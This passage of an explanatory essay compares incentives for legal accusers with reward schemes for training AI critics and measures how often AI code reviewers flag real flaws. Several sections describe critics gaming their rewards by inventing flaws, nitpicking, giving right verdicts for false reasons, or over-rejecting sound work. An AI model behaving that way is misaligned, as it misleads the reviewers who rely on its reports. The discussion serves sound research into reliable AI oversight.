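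After Frank's successful objection in the glucosamine case, the parties negotiated a new settlement. Three other people appealed against it, then dropped their appeals in exchange for a total of $130,000. Frank asked the courts to take the money from them, and in 2020 the appeals court ruled in his favour (*Pearson v. Target*). The payments predated the new rule and came to light only because Frank kept pursuing them. Since parties often kept such deals private, it is hard to measure how many the rule has prevented.

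### Private accusers and a government that can refuse

The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the US government's behalf when someone has defrauded it. Lawyers call these qui tam suits. The accuser files the complaint in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate before the defendant sees it. The government can then take over the case or leave the accuser to pursue it alone.

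Accusers earn nothing unless the case recovers money. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31*, an accuser normally receives 15–25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case and 25–30% if it does not. If the government takes over a case that rests mainly on public information, such as news reports, the accuser can receive at most 10%.

The law also deals with several kinds of noise. Once someone has sued, no other private person can bring a related suit based on the same facts. A court must dismiss a suit that repeats public allegations unless the government objects or the accuser was an original source of the information. A court can reduce the share of an accuser who planned the fraud, and an accuser convicted of a crime for taking part in it gets nothing. The last two rules address the worry that ERROR's bonuses might lead people to plant errors for profit.

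The penalty for being wrong is much weaker. If an accuser goes on alone and loses, the court may order him to pay the defendant's legal costs only if the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or brought mainly to harass. A person who brings a plausible but mistaken suit loses only what he and his lawyer spent on it. This protects honest accusers who take on powerful companies, but leaves the government to sort through many weak cases.

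Private accusers filed 1,297 suits in the year to September 2025, up from the previous record of 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Their suits accounted for over $5.3 billion of that year's record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. But that $6.8 billion includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, which had appealed and not yet paid, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026).

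The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* make it possible to compare the cases that the government pursued with those that it left to accusers:

| Settlements and judgments in private accusers' suits | Government pursued | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2025 | $3.1 billion | $2.3 billion |
| October 1986 to September 2025 | $53.1 billion | $7.9 billion |

The government has recently pursued about 22% of these suits, according to the Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026). That share only roughly measures how often accusers are right, since officials can decline a good case for lack of staff. Still, over four decades, suits that the government pursued brought in 87% of the money.

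Reading many bad complaints can be worthwhile if a few recover large sums. Accusers have filed 18,253 suits since 1986, and these have recovered an average of $3.3 million each, counting the suits that recovered nothing. The government keeps about $2.8 million of that after paying accusers their share. But these figures leave out what innocent defendants spend on lawyers, and a forty-year average is a poor guide to what one more suit is worth today.

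The newest suits may well be worth less. Since October 2023, more than 45% have come from "data miners", people or companies with no inside knowledge who search public data for signs of fraud. Many of them looked for fraud in pandemic loans to small businesses. The government has reached about 840 settlements and judgments over those loans, and more than three-quarters came from cases its own lawyers started. The Justice Department takes this as a sign that the private suits succeed less often.

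AI has made these complaints easier to write and harder to dismiss, as it did with bug reports to curl. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, quotes a defence lawyer who says allegations that would once have filled a paragraph now run to 10 to 20 pages with citations. Another says they take longer to rebut. Both lawyers work for the companies being sued, so they have an interest in complaining, but a former federal prosecutor also told Bantz that government lawyers were being overwhelmed.

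In April 2026 the department invited data miners to explain their methods and promised priority to those who check their findings before they sue. This resembles the track-record rules that bug bounties use, except that a newcomer can earn priority by showing good methods instead of past successes. Careless accusers can still file, though they may have to wait longer.

The government can also ask a court to dismiss a private suit, even if the accuser objects. It did so for 25 suits in 2025, a notable rise, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Qui Tam News* (2026). That is still few compared with the 1,297 new suits filed in the 2025 financial year.

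A recent case illustrates a weakness in this power. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran some of the test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported concerns about the trial to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. She then sued, claiming among other things that Pfizer had given the agency manipulated data. The government first left her to pursue the case, then moved to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence.

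On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, wrote for the court that the accuser may bring the suit but the claim still belongs to the government. The government had authorised and bought the vaccine, so the suit challenged the government's decisions as well as Pfizer's conduct, though Jackson's claims may well have been wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who can refuse to hear objections could reject one because it would embarrass her, for example if she had already recommended the hospital's plan to her director.

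Defendants have also argued that the Constitution bars private people from suing on the government's behalf. A federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024, reasoning that such accusers were officers whom the president had to appoint. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for the region, reversed that ruling because an accuser's role lasts only as long as the case. It sent two other arguments about presidential power back to the judge. Every appeals court to rule on the question has upheld the law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026), but three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in hearing a case on the question. Janssen raised the same challenge in its appeal, and the court hearing that appeal has sent the case to a mediator.

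### How a plan review differs from a lawsuit

The hospital could borrow two ideas from these cases with little change. It could pay for an objection only if it leads to a material change in the plan, much as Delaware pays lawyers only for material disclosures and the False Claims Act pays only when money is recovered. It could also let the reviewer refuse any payment to a critic, including one for withdrawing an objection. Both ideas depend on a reviewer who can recognise a material flaw. Paying advocates according to the decision is much riskier when the person deciding can't recognise one.

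Copying the English rule would be a mistake. In the earlier example, making the critic repay the $100 cost of checking a false objection would raise his threshold to about 50%, far above the reviewer's 10%. The rule is less harsh in court because a successful claimant receives the whole award, while a critic usually receives a small part of what his warning is worth.

Lawsuits are also slow and expensive enough to discourage many weak claims. The patient has to find $40,000, or a lawyer willing to risk it, before he can take his case to trial. An AI critic can file a hundred objections to the hospital's plan for a few dollars, and the reviewer may have to decide on them by the end of the week, without time for a hearing on each. Merger suits are a more useful comparison for her because they cost little to write and seldom reached trial.

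In court, people on both sides have something to lose. The doctor pays a lawyer to find every weakness in the patient's claim, and the patient fears a large bill if he loses. An AI planner could answer an AI critic's objections with little effort, but neither has money at stake. The company that runs the critic would pay any fine. To make the critic itself more careful, the developers would have to lower its reward in training when it makes a false objection.

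## What does each kind of reward teach an AI critic?

A training program can lower a critic's reward for a false objection only if it can detect one. Experts need a lot of time to judge every objection, so developers usually rely instead on people's ratings of the whole critique, a known verdict on the work, or the quality of the work after a revision. A critic can score well on any of these without finding a real flaw.

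### Human ratings

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is still a clear example of training on human ratings. McAleese and colleagues had contractors add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing AI critic on the code and looked for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one made from his own description of the bug. He rated each from 1 to 7 for overall helpfulness, and rated it separately for missed bugs, nitpicks and invented flaws, because a critique can catch a serious bug and also make a false claim. But only the overall ranking counted towards CriticGPT's reward. Contractors were asked to favour accurate, complete and concise critiques without nitpicks, so the penalty for an invented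 flaw depended on how much each contractor minded it.

Contractors could easily tell whether a critique had caught the bug they had just added, but not whether its other claims were true. If a rater accepts an obscure claim about a programming library without checking it, training favours more claims like it. Contractors also tended to rate their own critiques more highly than independent raters did.

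Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse at finding both added and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues measured this with GPT-4 as the judge and did not repeat the comparison with people. They suspect that raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for, which made the reward model worse.

Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with natural bugs and more than 80% of the time on code with added bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the added bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented flaws than ChatGPT but many more than people did. People who edited its drafts wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, with less noise than CriticGPT produced by itself.

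CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, people agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second rater marked such answers down only 6% of the time.

Training alone had made CriticGPT cautious. More of its claims were right, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search step. The program generates 28 critiques of the same code, forcing the model to highlight passages and comment on them, and picks the one with the highest

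score = reward model's score + (bonus × number of highlighted passages)

Suppose the search has produced three candidates:

| Highlighted passages | Reward model's score | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 0.2 | Total with a bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | **2.5** | 2.9 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | **3.1** |

The bonus rewards every objection, right or wrong. It does less harm than the hospital's bounty would if nobody reviewed the objections, because the reward model has already given low scores to critiques that look bad. Users can also change the bonus without retraining the critic. The standard setting produced about four highlighted passages per critique. With a higher bonus, the critic catches more bugs but adds more noise, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best. For the hospital's reviewer, the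 best balance would depend on how many objections she has time to check.

### Agreement with a known verdict

Developers can avoid most of the rating work by training the critic on answers they already know to be right or wrong. A program then checks the critic's verdict on each answer against the known one. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic for the work of AI coding agents. For more than 90% of its training examples, the known verdict came from unit tests, which automatically check whether a piece of a program works.

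In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this idea to mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score AI-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic had to list the problems it found and then give its own score. As long as it followed the required format, it earned

reward = 1 − |critic's score − experts' score|

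This formula doesn't use the list of problems. Suppose a proof has a fatal error in line 4, so the experts score it 0. A critic that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in line 9 earns 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, the same as a critic that found the real error. In the hospital's case, the critic would correctly advise against the plan but wrongly claim that it has no backup. The reviewer would find the backup at step 12 and might then approve the plan.

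AI critics often reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from the first half of 2026 or earlier on 888 AI-written proofs. On average, the models rejected 57% of the invalid proofs, but they rejected only 45% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis well enough. So about one correct rejection in five had a wrong or incomplete explanation. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the share was one in four.

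Shao and colleagues' cure was to check the critique as well as the verdict, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated a set of critiques by whether the problems existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those ratings, and its rating became part of the critic's reward:

reward = format × agreement with the experts' score × meta-verification score

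The table shows the results of both formulas for the proof with the error in line 4. These results assume that the meta-verifier judges correctly and gives half marks to a critique that mixes a real flaw with an invented one.

| Critique | Agreement | Meta-verification | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0, names line 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0, invents an error in line 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
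| Scores it 0, names line 4 and invents an error in line 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 1, names no error | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying matters here. If the program averaged the two scores instead, the invented error in line 9 would still earn 0.5.

After this change, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the critic had just been trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings, so the increase shows that it learned what the meta-verifier rewards. Experts would have to rate the new critiques to show how much of the increase comes from the critic inventing fewer flaws.

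Ball (2025) reports what looks like a more direct result in *CAPE*. CAPE is a method for training models to follow written requirements, and it uses the same three-part reward. Ball writes that critics invented problems 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it. Where he gives these figures, he does not say who judged which problems were invented, which critiques he counted, or whether the percentages are of problems or of whole critiques. CAPE also uses its meta-verifier to delete doubtful problems from finished critiques, so some or all of the drop could come from this filtering rather than from critics inventing fewer problems.

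AI critics also seem slow to learn not to invent problems. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes an AI reviewer of scientific papers trained with several separate rewards, including one for avoiding hallucinations. The reviewer mastered the required format within 100 training steps, but its score for avoiding hallucinations was still rising near the end of training.

Kong and colleagues trained their own critic with a meta-verification reward, and also gave the meta-verifier an expert analysis of each proof to compare critiques with. The experts read each proof to the end and marked both the minor slips and the first fatal error. With this analysis, the meta-verifier agreed with human judges 96.7% of the time. Many earlier datasets mark only the first error. AI-written proofs often contain a small slip before the serious mistake, so a critic trained on first errors would learn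 to report nitpicks.

Kong and colleagues also had to stop the critic from rejecting too many proofs. The proofs their experts had marked were mostly difficult, and many were wrong. If 80% of the training proofs are wrong, a critic that rejects everything is right 80% of the time. To include more sound proofs in the training, the team added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the roughly 2,000 marked ones. Their finished system, which accepts a proof only if all eight runs of the critic accept it, beat GPT-5.5 on a separate set of proofs. That test scored only the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the explanations improved too.

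A plan critic also has to persuade the reviewer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes an experiment that rewarded a critic for convincing an AI judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved, but slowly. The judge may have been too erratic to give a clear signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

### Improvement after the critique

Another approach is to give the critique to the model that wrote the plan, let it revise, and reward the critic if the revision is better. This seems close to what the hospital wants, because an objection that leads to a better plan was probably useful.

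Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version of this reward critique utility. For each critique, the original model writes five revisions. An AI judge compares each revision with the original and gives it 1 if it is better, 0.5 if they are equally good and 0 if it is worse. The reward is the average:

critique utility = sum of the revisions' scores ÷ number of revisions

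If three revisions are better, one is equal and one is worse, the critique's reward is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. Judges sometimes favour whichever answer they read first, so Yu and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders.

The researchers trained critics on five kinds of task, from summarising to writing code, and tested them with GPT-4 as the judge. With a small Llama 2 model as the critic, average utility rose from 70.8% to 81.1% with training. The usual alternative, in which an AI judge compares the critiques themselves, reached only 72.3%.

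But models that revised their own answers without a critic scored 72.6%, slightly more than with the untrained critic. Much of the measured critique utility therefore comes from having a second try. This need not ruin the training, since all critiques of the same answer share that benefit, but a high score is weak evidence that a critique was right.

The formula also ignores how much a revision improves the plan. A revision that corrects one old department name scores 1, the same as one that saves the patients' allergy records, because both are better than the original. And if the critic correctly says that nothing needs changing, the model leaves the plan alone and the critic gets 0.5, which is less than it would have earned for a nitpick. A critic trained on utility alone would therefore have an incentive to find something wrong with every plan.

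Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, combined this idea with a known verdict. They first trained a critic to imitate another model's critiques of maths answers. It judged 80.6% of answers correctly on problems from a 2025 American maths contest, but its critiques barely helped: the solver, the model that answers the problems, went from 14.4% correct to 15.0%. Many of its verdicts were right for bad reasons, and its advice was often vague. They then trained it further with

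reward = 1 if the verdict is right + λ × share of revisions that are correct

The second part counts only when the critic rejects a wrong answer, and λ sets its weight. If λ is 1, the critic rejects a wrong answer, and three of eight revisions are correct, the critic earns 1.375. It earns 1 for approving a correct answer, so unlike critique utility, this reward does not penalize it for having no objection.

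Training on the verdict alone raised the solver to 18.5%, and further training with both parts raised it to 21.2%. A stronger solver gained less from the second part. Its score rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on the same contest and fell from 73.5% to 72.8% on the previous year's. Because the training with both parts came after the training on the verdict alone, extra training may explain some of the gain.

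A critic can still earn reward by inventing a flaw. If the answer is wrong, the critic gets 1 for saying so, whatever reason it gives, and it gets more if the solver happens to find the real mistake while looking for the invented one. A critic could also solve the problem itself and hand over the answer. Tang and colleagues removed critiques from the first stage of training if they risked giving away the solution. At the hospital, a critic that rewrites the plan might improve it, but the reviewer would then have a second long plan to check and no objections to help her.

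Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, use a stricter test. Like meta-verification, it requires a critique to meet two conditions. The revised answer must be correct, and a separate check must find the critique relevant and useful. They warn that without the separate check, vague or irrelevant critiques would pass when the model had corrected its answer on its own. They use the test to choose training examples for the stronger model that receives the critiques, not for the critic, but a developer could use it to reward a critic.

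Their experiments show why the second check is needed. On a test of following instructions, a model given sixteen tries at each task got at least one right on 77.8% of tasks. When it revised its answers with help from a weaker critic, this rose to 90.8%. Jin and colleagues then deliberately gave it bad critiques, choosing where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and it still reached 88.0%. On hard science questions, it reached 83.3% with bad critiques and 83.8% with no critique. How well improvement measures the quality of a critique seems to depend heavily on the task.

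### Why critics become timid or harsh

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests three rewards that depend only on the solver's answers. The first is 1 if the revised answer is correct. The second is the change in correctness from the original answer to the revised one. The third is highest when the revision turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| Original answer → revised answer | Final answer | Change | Correction |
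|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

On school maths problems, critics trained with the final-answer and change rewards rarely spoiled right answers but did not get much better at fixing wrong ones. The critic trained with the correction reward fixed more wrong answers but kept causing the solver to abandon right ones.

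The filing threshold helps explain this. Call p the chance that the answer is wrong, g the chance that an objection leads the solver to fix a wrong answer, and h the chance that an objection leads it to spoil a right one. If the critic approves, assume the answer stays the same. Under the final-answer reward, objecting pays when

p × g > (1 − p) × h

which means p > h ÷ (g + h). The change reward gives the same threshold, because it only subtracts the original answer's score, which the critic cannot affect. Under the correction reward a spoiled answer costs just 0.2, so the threshold falls to 0.2h ÷ (g + 0.2h).

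Suppose an objection fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 40% of right ones. Under the final-answer and change rewards, the critic should object only if it is at least 67% sure that the answer is wrong. Under the correction reward, it should object if it is at least 29% sure.

These thresholds matter only because the critic is unsure. If it always knew whether an answer was right, all three rewards would lead it to object to wrong answers and approve right ones. Xi and colleagues found that none of the three taught it to tell right answers from wrong ones. As training went on, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer and worse at judging the other.

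Their method therefore has two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and nothing otherwise, and the solver does not revise anything. In the second, it earns

reward = 1 if the revised answer is correct + 0.2 if the verdict is right − a penalty for drifting away from the first-stage critic

The last two terms preserve the critic's ability to judge. The table shows results for a small model on a standard set of competition maths problems. CTRL, an earlier method, rewards only the outcome of the revision.

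| Critic | Answers correct after revision | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, but no verdict reward or drift penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both, complete | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The complete method did best. Compared with CTRL, it judged 13.5 percentage points more answers correctly but led to only 2.5 points more correct revisions. Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell the solver how to fix it. The verdict reward also has the weakness that Shao and colleagues found, since the critic can still reject a wrong answer for an invented reason.

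A reward based on revision also depends on how the solver reacts to criticism. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the model that receives the criticism. It earned 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and lost 1 for abandoning a right answer and 0.1 for staying wrong. Across three sets of science questions, the smaller of their two models went from 38.2% to 51.5% correct after criticism. Rewarding only the final answer helped very little.

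Training a planner to resist bad objections is useful, but it would make the final-answer reward worse at discouraging the critic from raising them. In the earlier example, suppose this training cuts the share of right answers that the solver spoils from 40% to 2%. The critic's threshold under the final-answer reward then falls from 67% to 9%, because false objections rarely damage the answer. The critic would have reason to send many more of them, and the hospital's reviewer would have to read them all. No experiment here tested this combination, but a developer who trains both models should also penalize the critic directly for false objections.

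### Separating the search from the check

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) divides the critic's job in two. Its system, OSVerify, first splits a mathematical solution into smaller and smaller parts and asks a model to look for errors in each part and in the whole. This finds many possible errors, including a lot of noise. A second model, the validator, then reads the full solution with one proposed error at a time and labels that error "substantial", "minor" or "not real". OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator is confident enough that at least one error is substantial.

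This assumes that checking a named error is easier than finding one. On research-level problems, the same model scored 0.90 when judging named errors and 0.68 when judging whole solutions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Nie and colleagues trained only the validator, rewarding it for correctly deciding whether each proposed error is substantial. They based the labels on solutions already known to be right or wrong. If a solution was right, they labelled every proposed error as not substantial. If it was wrong, they gave an untrained validator the reference answer and ran it five times on each error. They labelled the error substantial if at least three runs judged it substantial, and discarded it otherwise.

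This avoids paying people to label each objection, but it leaves the validator a shortcut. Every substantial error in the training data comes from a wrong solution, and every other error comes from a right one. The validator could therefore get full marks by judging whether the solution is right and ignoring the error it is supposed to check. Nie and colleagues could remove the shortcut by keeping some of the discarded errors, once an expert had confirmed that they were minor or imaginary.

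They tested the system with a limit of wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions. The table shows how many invalid solutions the system caught using a fairly weak model, which they chose so that the problems would be hard. "Voting" means asking the model for many verdicts on the whole solution and rejecting the solution if enough of them are negative.

| Problems | Voting | OSVerify, untrained | OSVerify, trained validator |
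|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Dividing the job accounts for most of the improvement. Training the validator helped a great deal on the competition problems, a little on the research problems and not at all on H2V. Overall, dividing the job left people with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, and training the validator increased the reduction to 57%. A hospital could expect a smaller reduction, because Nie and colleagues knew which solutions were valid when they set the cut-off for rejection.

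The design also resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to assign easy-to-measure tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could reward the searching model for recall and let it produce noise, as long as the validator removes the noise before the reviewer sees it.

### How the rewards compare

The table follows from the formulas and assumes that the critic has no other reason to be honest. "Sound work" means work with no material flaws.

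| Reward | Invented flaws | Nitpicks | Silence on sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (McAleese and colleagues) | Lose reward if the rater notices | Lose reward, but raters often disagree about them | Rarely comes up, because most training code had a bug |
| Correct verdict only | Full reward if the work is bad for another reason | No effect unless they change the verdict | Full reward |
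| Verdict × meta-verification (Shao and colleagues) | Little or none if the meta-verifier notices | Little or none if they do not justify the score | Full reward |
| Correct final answer only | Lose reward only if the solver acts on them and spoils its answer | Usually no effect | Full reward |
| Critique utility (Yu and colleagues) | Can score well if the revision improves anyway | Same reward as a serious flaw | 0.5, less than for a useful nitpick |
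| Verdict + improvement (Tang and colleagues) | Keep the verdict reward if the work is bad | No effect unless they change the verdict | Full reward for the verdict |
| Checking one objection at a time (Nie and colleagues) | Validator learns to reject them | Validator learns to reject them | Full reward for rejecting every false objection |

Of these rewards, meta-verification does the most to discourage invented flaws without penalizing a critic for reporting nothing, and it is the best starting point for a plan critic. But most of these rewards come from work on mathematics, where one fatal error is enough to decide the verdict. The hospital plan has four material flaws. A critic that reports only the problem of patients with matching names and birth dates has given a correct verdict and a true reason, so it can earn full marks under Shao and colleagues' formula while missing the other three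 flaws.

To teach the critic to keep looking, a developer would have to reward it for each flaw separately. McAleese and colleagues did part of this by asking raters about each added bug in turn, and Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier takes into account how many of the known errors a critique covers. Both methods need a list of the flaws in advance. A developer could instead use the improvement reward and count a revised plan as correct only if all four flaws are gone, but someone would still have to know which flaws to check for.

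## How much of what AI critics flag today is real?

OpenAI's automatic code reviewer is an AI critic that checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that someone else usually reviews before they go in. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, as well as all of OpenAI's own.

### When a comment is worth showing

Under the rule that Trębacz and colleagues use for the reviewer, a comment is worth showing if this value is positive:

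value of a comment = (p × saving) − cost of checking − ((1 − p) × harm from a false alarm)

Here p is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose a critic objects to step 29 of the hospital plan and has a 40% chance of being right. A correct warning would save the staff five hours, and checking it takes 15 minutes. A false alarm would cost them a further hour, perhaps because they postpone part of the move while the reviewer looks into it. In minutes, the value is

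(0.4 × 300) − 15 − (0.6 × 60) = 69

so the critic should show the objection. If its chance of being right were only 10%, the value would be −39 minutes and the critic should leave it out. The break-even point is about 21%. It would be only 5% if false alarms did no harm beyond the time spent checking them, so even a modest amount of harm calls for a much choosier critic.

People bypass noisy tools, so Trębacz and colleagues put precision first and tried to raise recall only when doing so did not reduce precision. Users can change this balance with written instructions, asking for anything from only the most certain and critical problems to every possible finding. The measured precision of such a critic therefore depends on these instructions as well as on the model.

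The priorities are reversed when OpenAI uses a critic to train a model that writes code. No one reads the critic's output, so false alarms waste no one's time, and Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive critic if it catches more mistakes. A training critic can also have extra information about the task, while one that reviews real work often has to infer what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one critic for both jobs. For example, a model trained with an over-sensitive critic might learn to write overly cautious code.

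When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of a program, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. It found more of the important problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole program and run code. A critic of the hospital plan would probably improve in the same way if it could read the laboratory's and pharmacy's technical documents.

### What developers do with the comments

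Authors change their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. The rate is 53% for pull requests written by people and 46% for those written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

This figure is a rough guide to how many comments are right. Programmers may make a pointless change because it is quicker than arguing, especially if Codex can do it for them. They may also leave a real bug alone because it isn't worth fixing. The figure also leaves out every bug the reviewer missed.

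*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) looked at 54,713 comments that three AI agents made on 341 public software projects.

| Agent | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

"Resolved" means that someone on the project closed the discussion, whether or not the comment was useful.

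Acceptance rates varied somewhat by type of comment. By the study's counts, developers accepted about 74% of comments on matters such as documentation, naming and code organisation, compared with 67% of comments on what the code does. They accepted 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made change and 64.6% of those that did not. The highest rate, 83.7%, was for a small group of comments with no explanation, most of them about wording, layout or names.

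Developers therefore seem most willing to accept comments that are easy to act on, many of which are nitpicks. Training a critic to maximise this acceptance rate might well teach it to find more nitpicks. Copilot's lead may partly reflect this preference for easy fixes, since only 18% of its resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex.

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that remained unresolved.

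| What the developer's reply amounted to | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but did not mark it resolved | 114 |
| The code was like that on purpose | 112 |
| The comment was wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| The matter needed more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to a colleague or back to an agent | 31 |
| Put the change off until later | 25 |
| The weakness was an acceptable trade-off | 19 |
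| The code already contained the fix | 12 |
| Dismissed the comment as worthless | 11 |
| Unclear | 4 |

About 17% of these comments described a problem that did not exist, including those where the agent had overlooked an existing fix. The hospital's critic makes that mistake when it asks for a backup that is already in step 12. Another 28% concerned something the developers had chosen or knowingly accepted. A list of accepted risks might have prevented those comments.

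These shares may not hold for unresolved comments in general, because developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 and their views on the rest are unknown.

### When the critic is right and the answer key is wrong

A more direct test is to give critics programs already known to be right or wrong. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) did this with five language models and three sets of short Python programs. Each program came in a correct version and a buggy one, and the models had to decide whether the code met a written requirement.

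The models rejected a lot of code that was labelled correct. In one set, GPT-4o rejected 43 of 164 correct programs when it had to give only a verdict, and 120 when it also had to explain the verdict and propose a fix. But the longer instructions also reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from four to none.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 of these rejections. Nearly half were claims of a mistake in the program's logic, and 14% relied on a requirement the models had made up. Complaints about speed or style were rare. If the labels were right, most of this noise was invented flaws rather than nitpicks.

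In November 2026, Farrag repeated the test with six newer models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and found that many labels were wrong. The table shows how often models rejected programs labelled correct. Its first row is Farrag's average of Jin and Chen's results.

| | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
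| After an audit of the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After further investigation of disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The biggest drop came before Farrag corrected any labels. Better models probably explain much of it, though other parts of the set-up changed too. The third row also includes Java programs and uses a stricter way of reading the verdicts, so the audit may not explain all of the drop in that row.

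In the largest set, 252 buggy programs were labeled correct because the code meant to test them never ran the tests and passed any program that loaded. Farrag ran the tests, removed programs found to be mislabeled, and then examined programs that the models had still rejected. In total, 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct failed on valid inputs. One round of checking found 39 of them, and a model had already named the defect in 29 of those.

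The rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected. They also depend on what counts as a flaw. Some programs failed only on extremely large or small numbers, and counting those programs as correct would raise the rates to 5.0% and 8.7%. An objection to such a program is only a nitpick if no one will ever use numbers that extreme.

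Asking the models for more than a verdict still added false alarms. On the audited programs, the false alarm rate rose from 10.6% to 14.0% when the models had to explain their verdicts, and to 16.0% when they also had to propose a fix. But a reviewer needs an explanation to check an objection. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, the explanation identified the actual bug 99.5% of the time, according to AI judges, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the tests. Such explanations and fixes seem worth a few more false alarms.

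For programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, 28.9% of the proposed fixes for invented flaws failed the tests or did not run. A developer who accepted one of these fixes without testing it would have broken working code, which is the kind of harm that OpenAI's rule subtracts.

The share of objections that are right also depends on how many flaws there are. The next table uses the lowest error rates for reviews with an explanation and a fix. The last row extends Farrag's calculation to a case with very few bugs.

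| Buggy programs in every 100 | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 88% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% |

The critic is equally good in all three rows, so as planners improve, a larger share of what critics report will be noise unless the critics improve too. If a critic could judge the hospital plan's 60 steps one at a time with these error rates, it would raise about four real objections and three false ones. This estimate is optimistic because the laboratory flaw does not show up in any single step.

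### Eighty agents and one test

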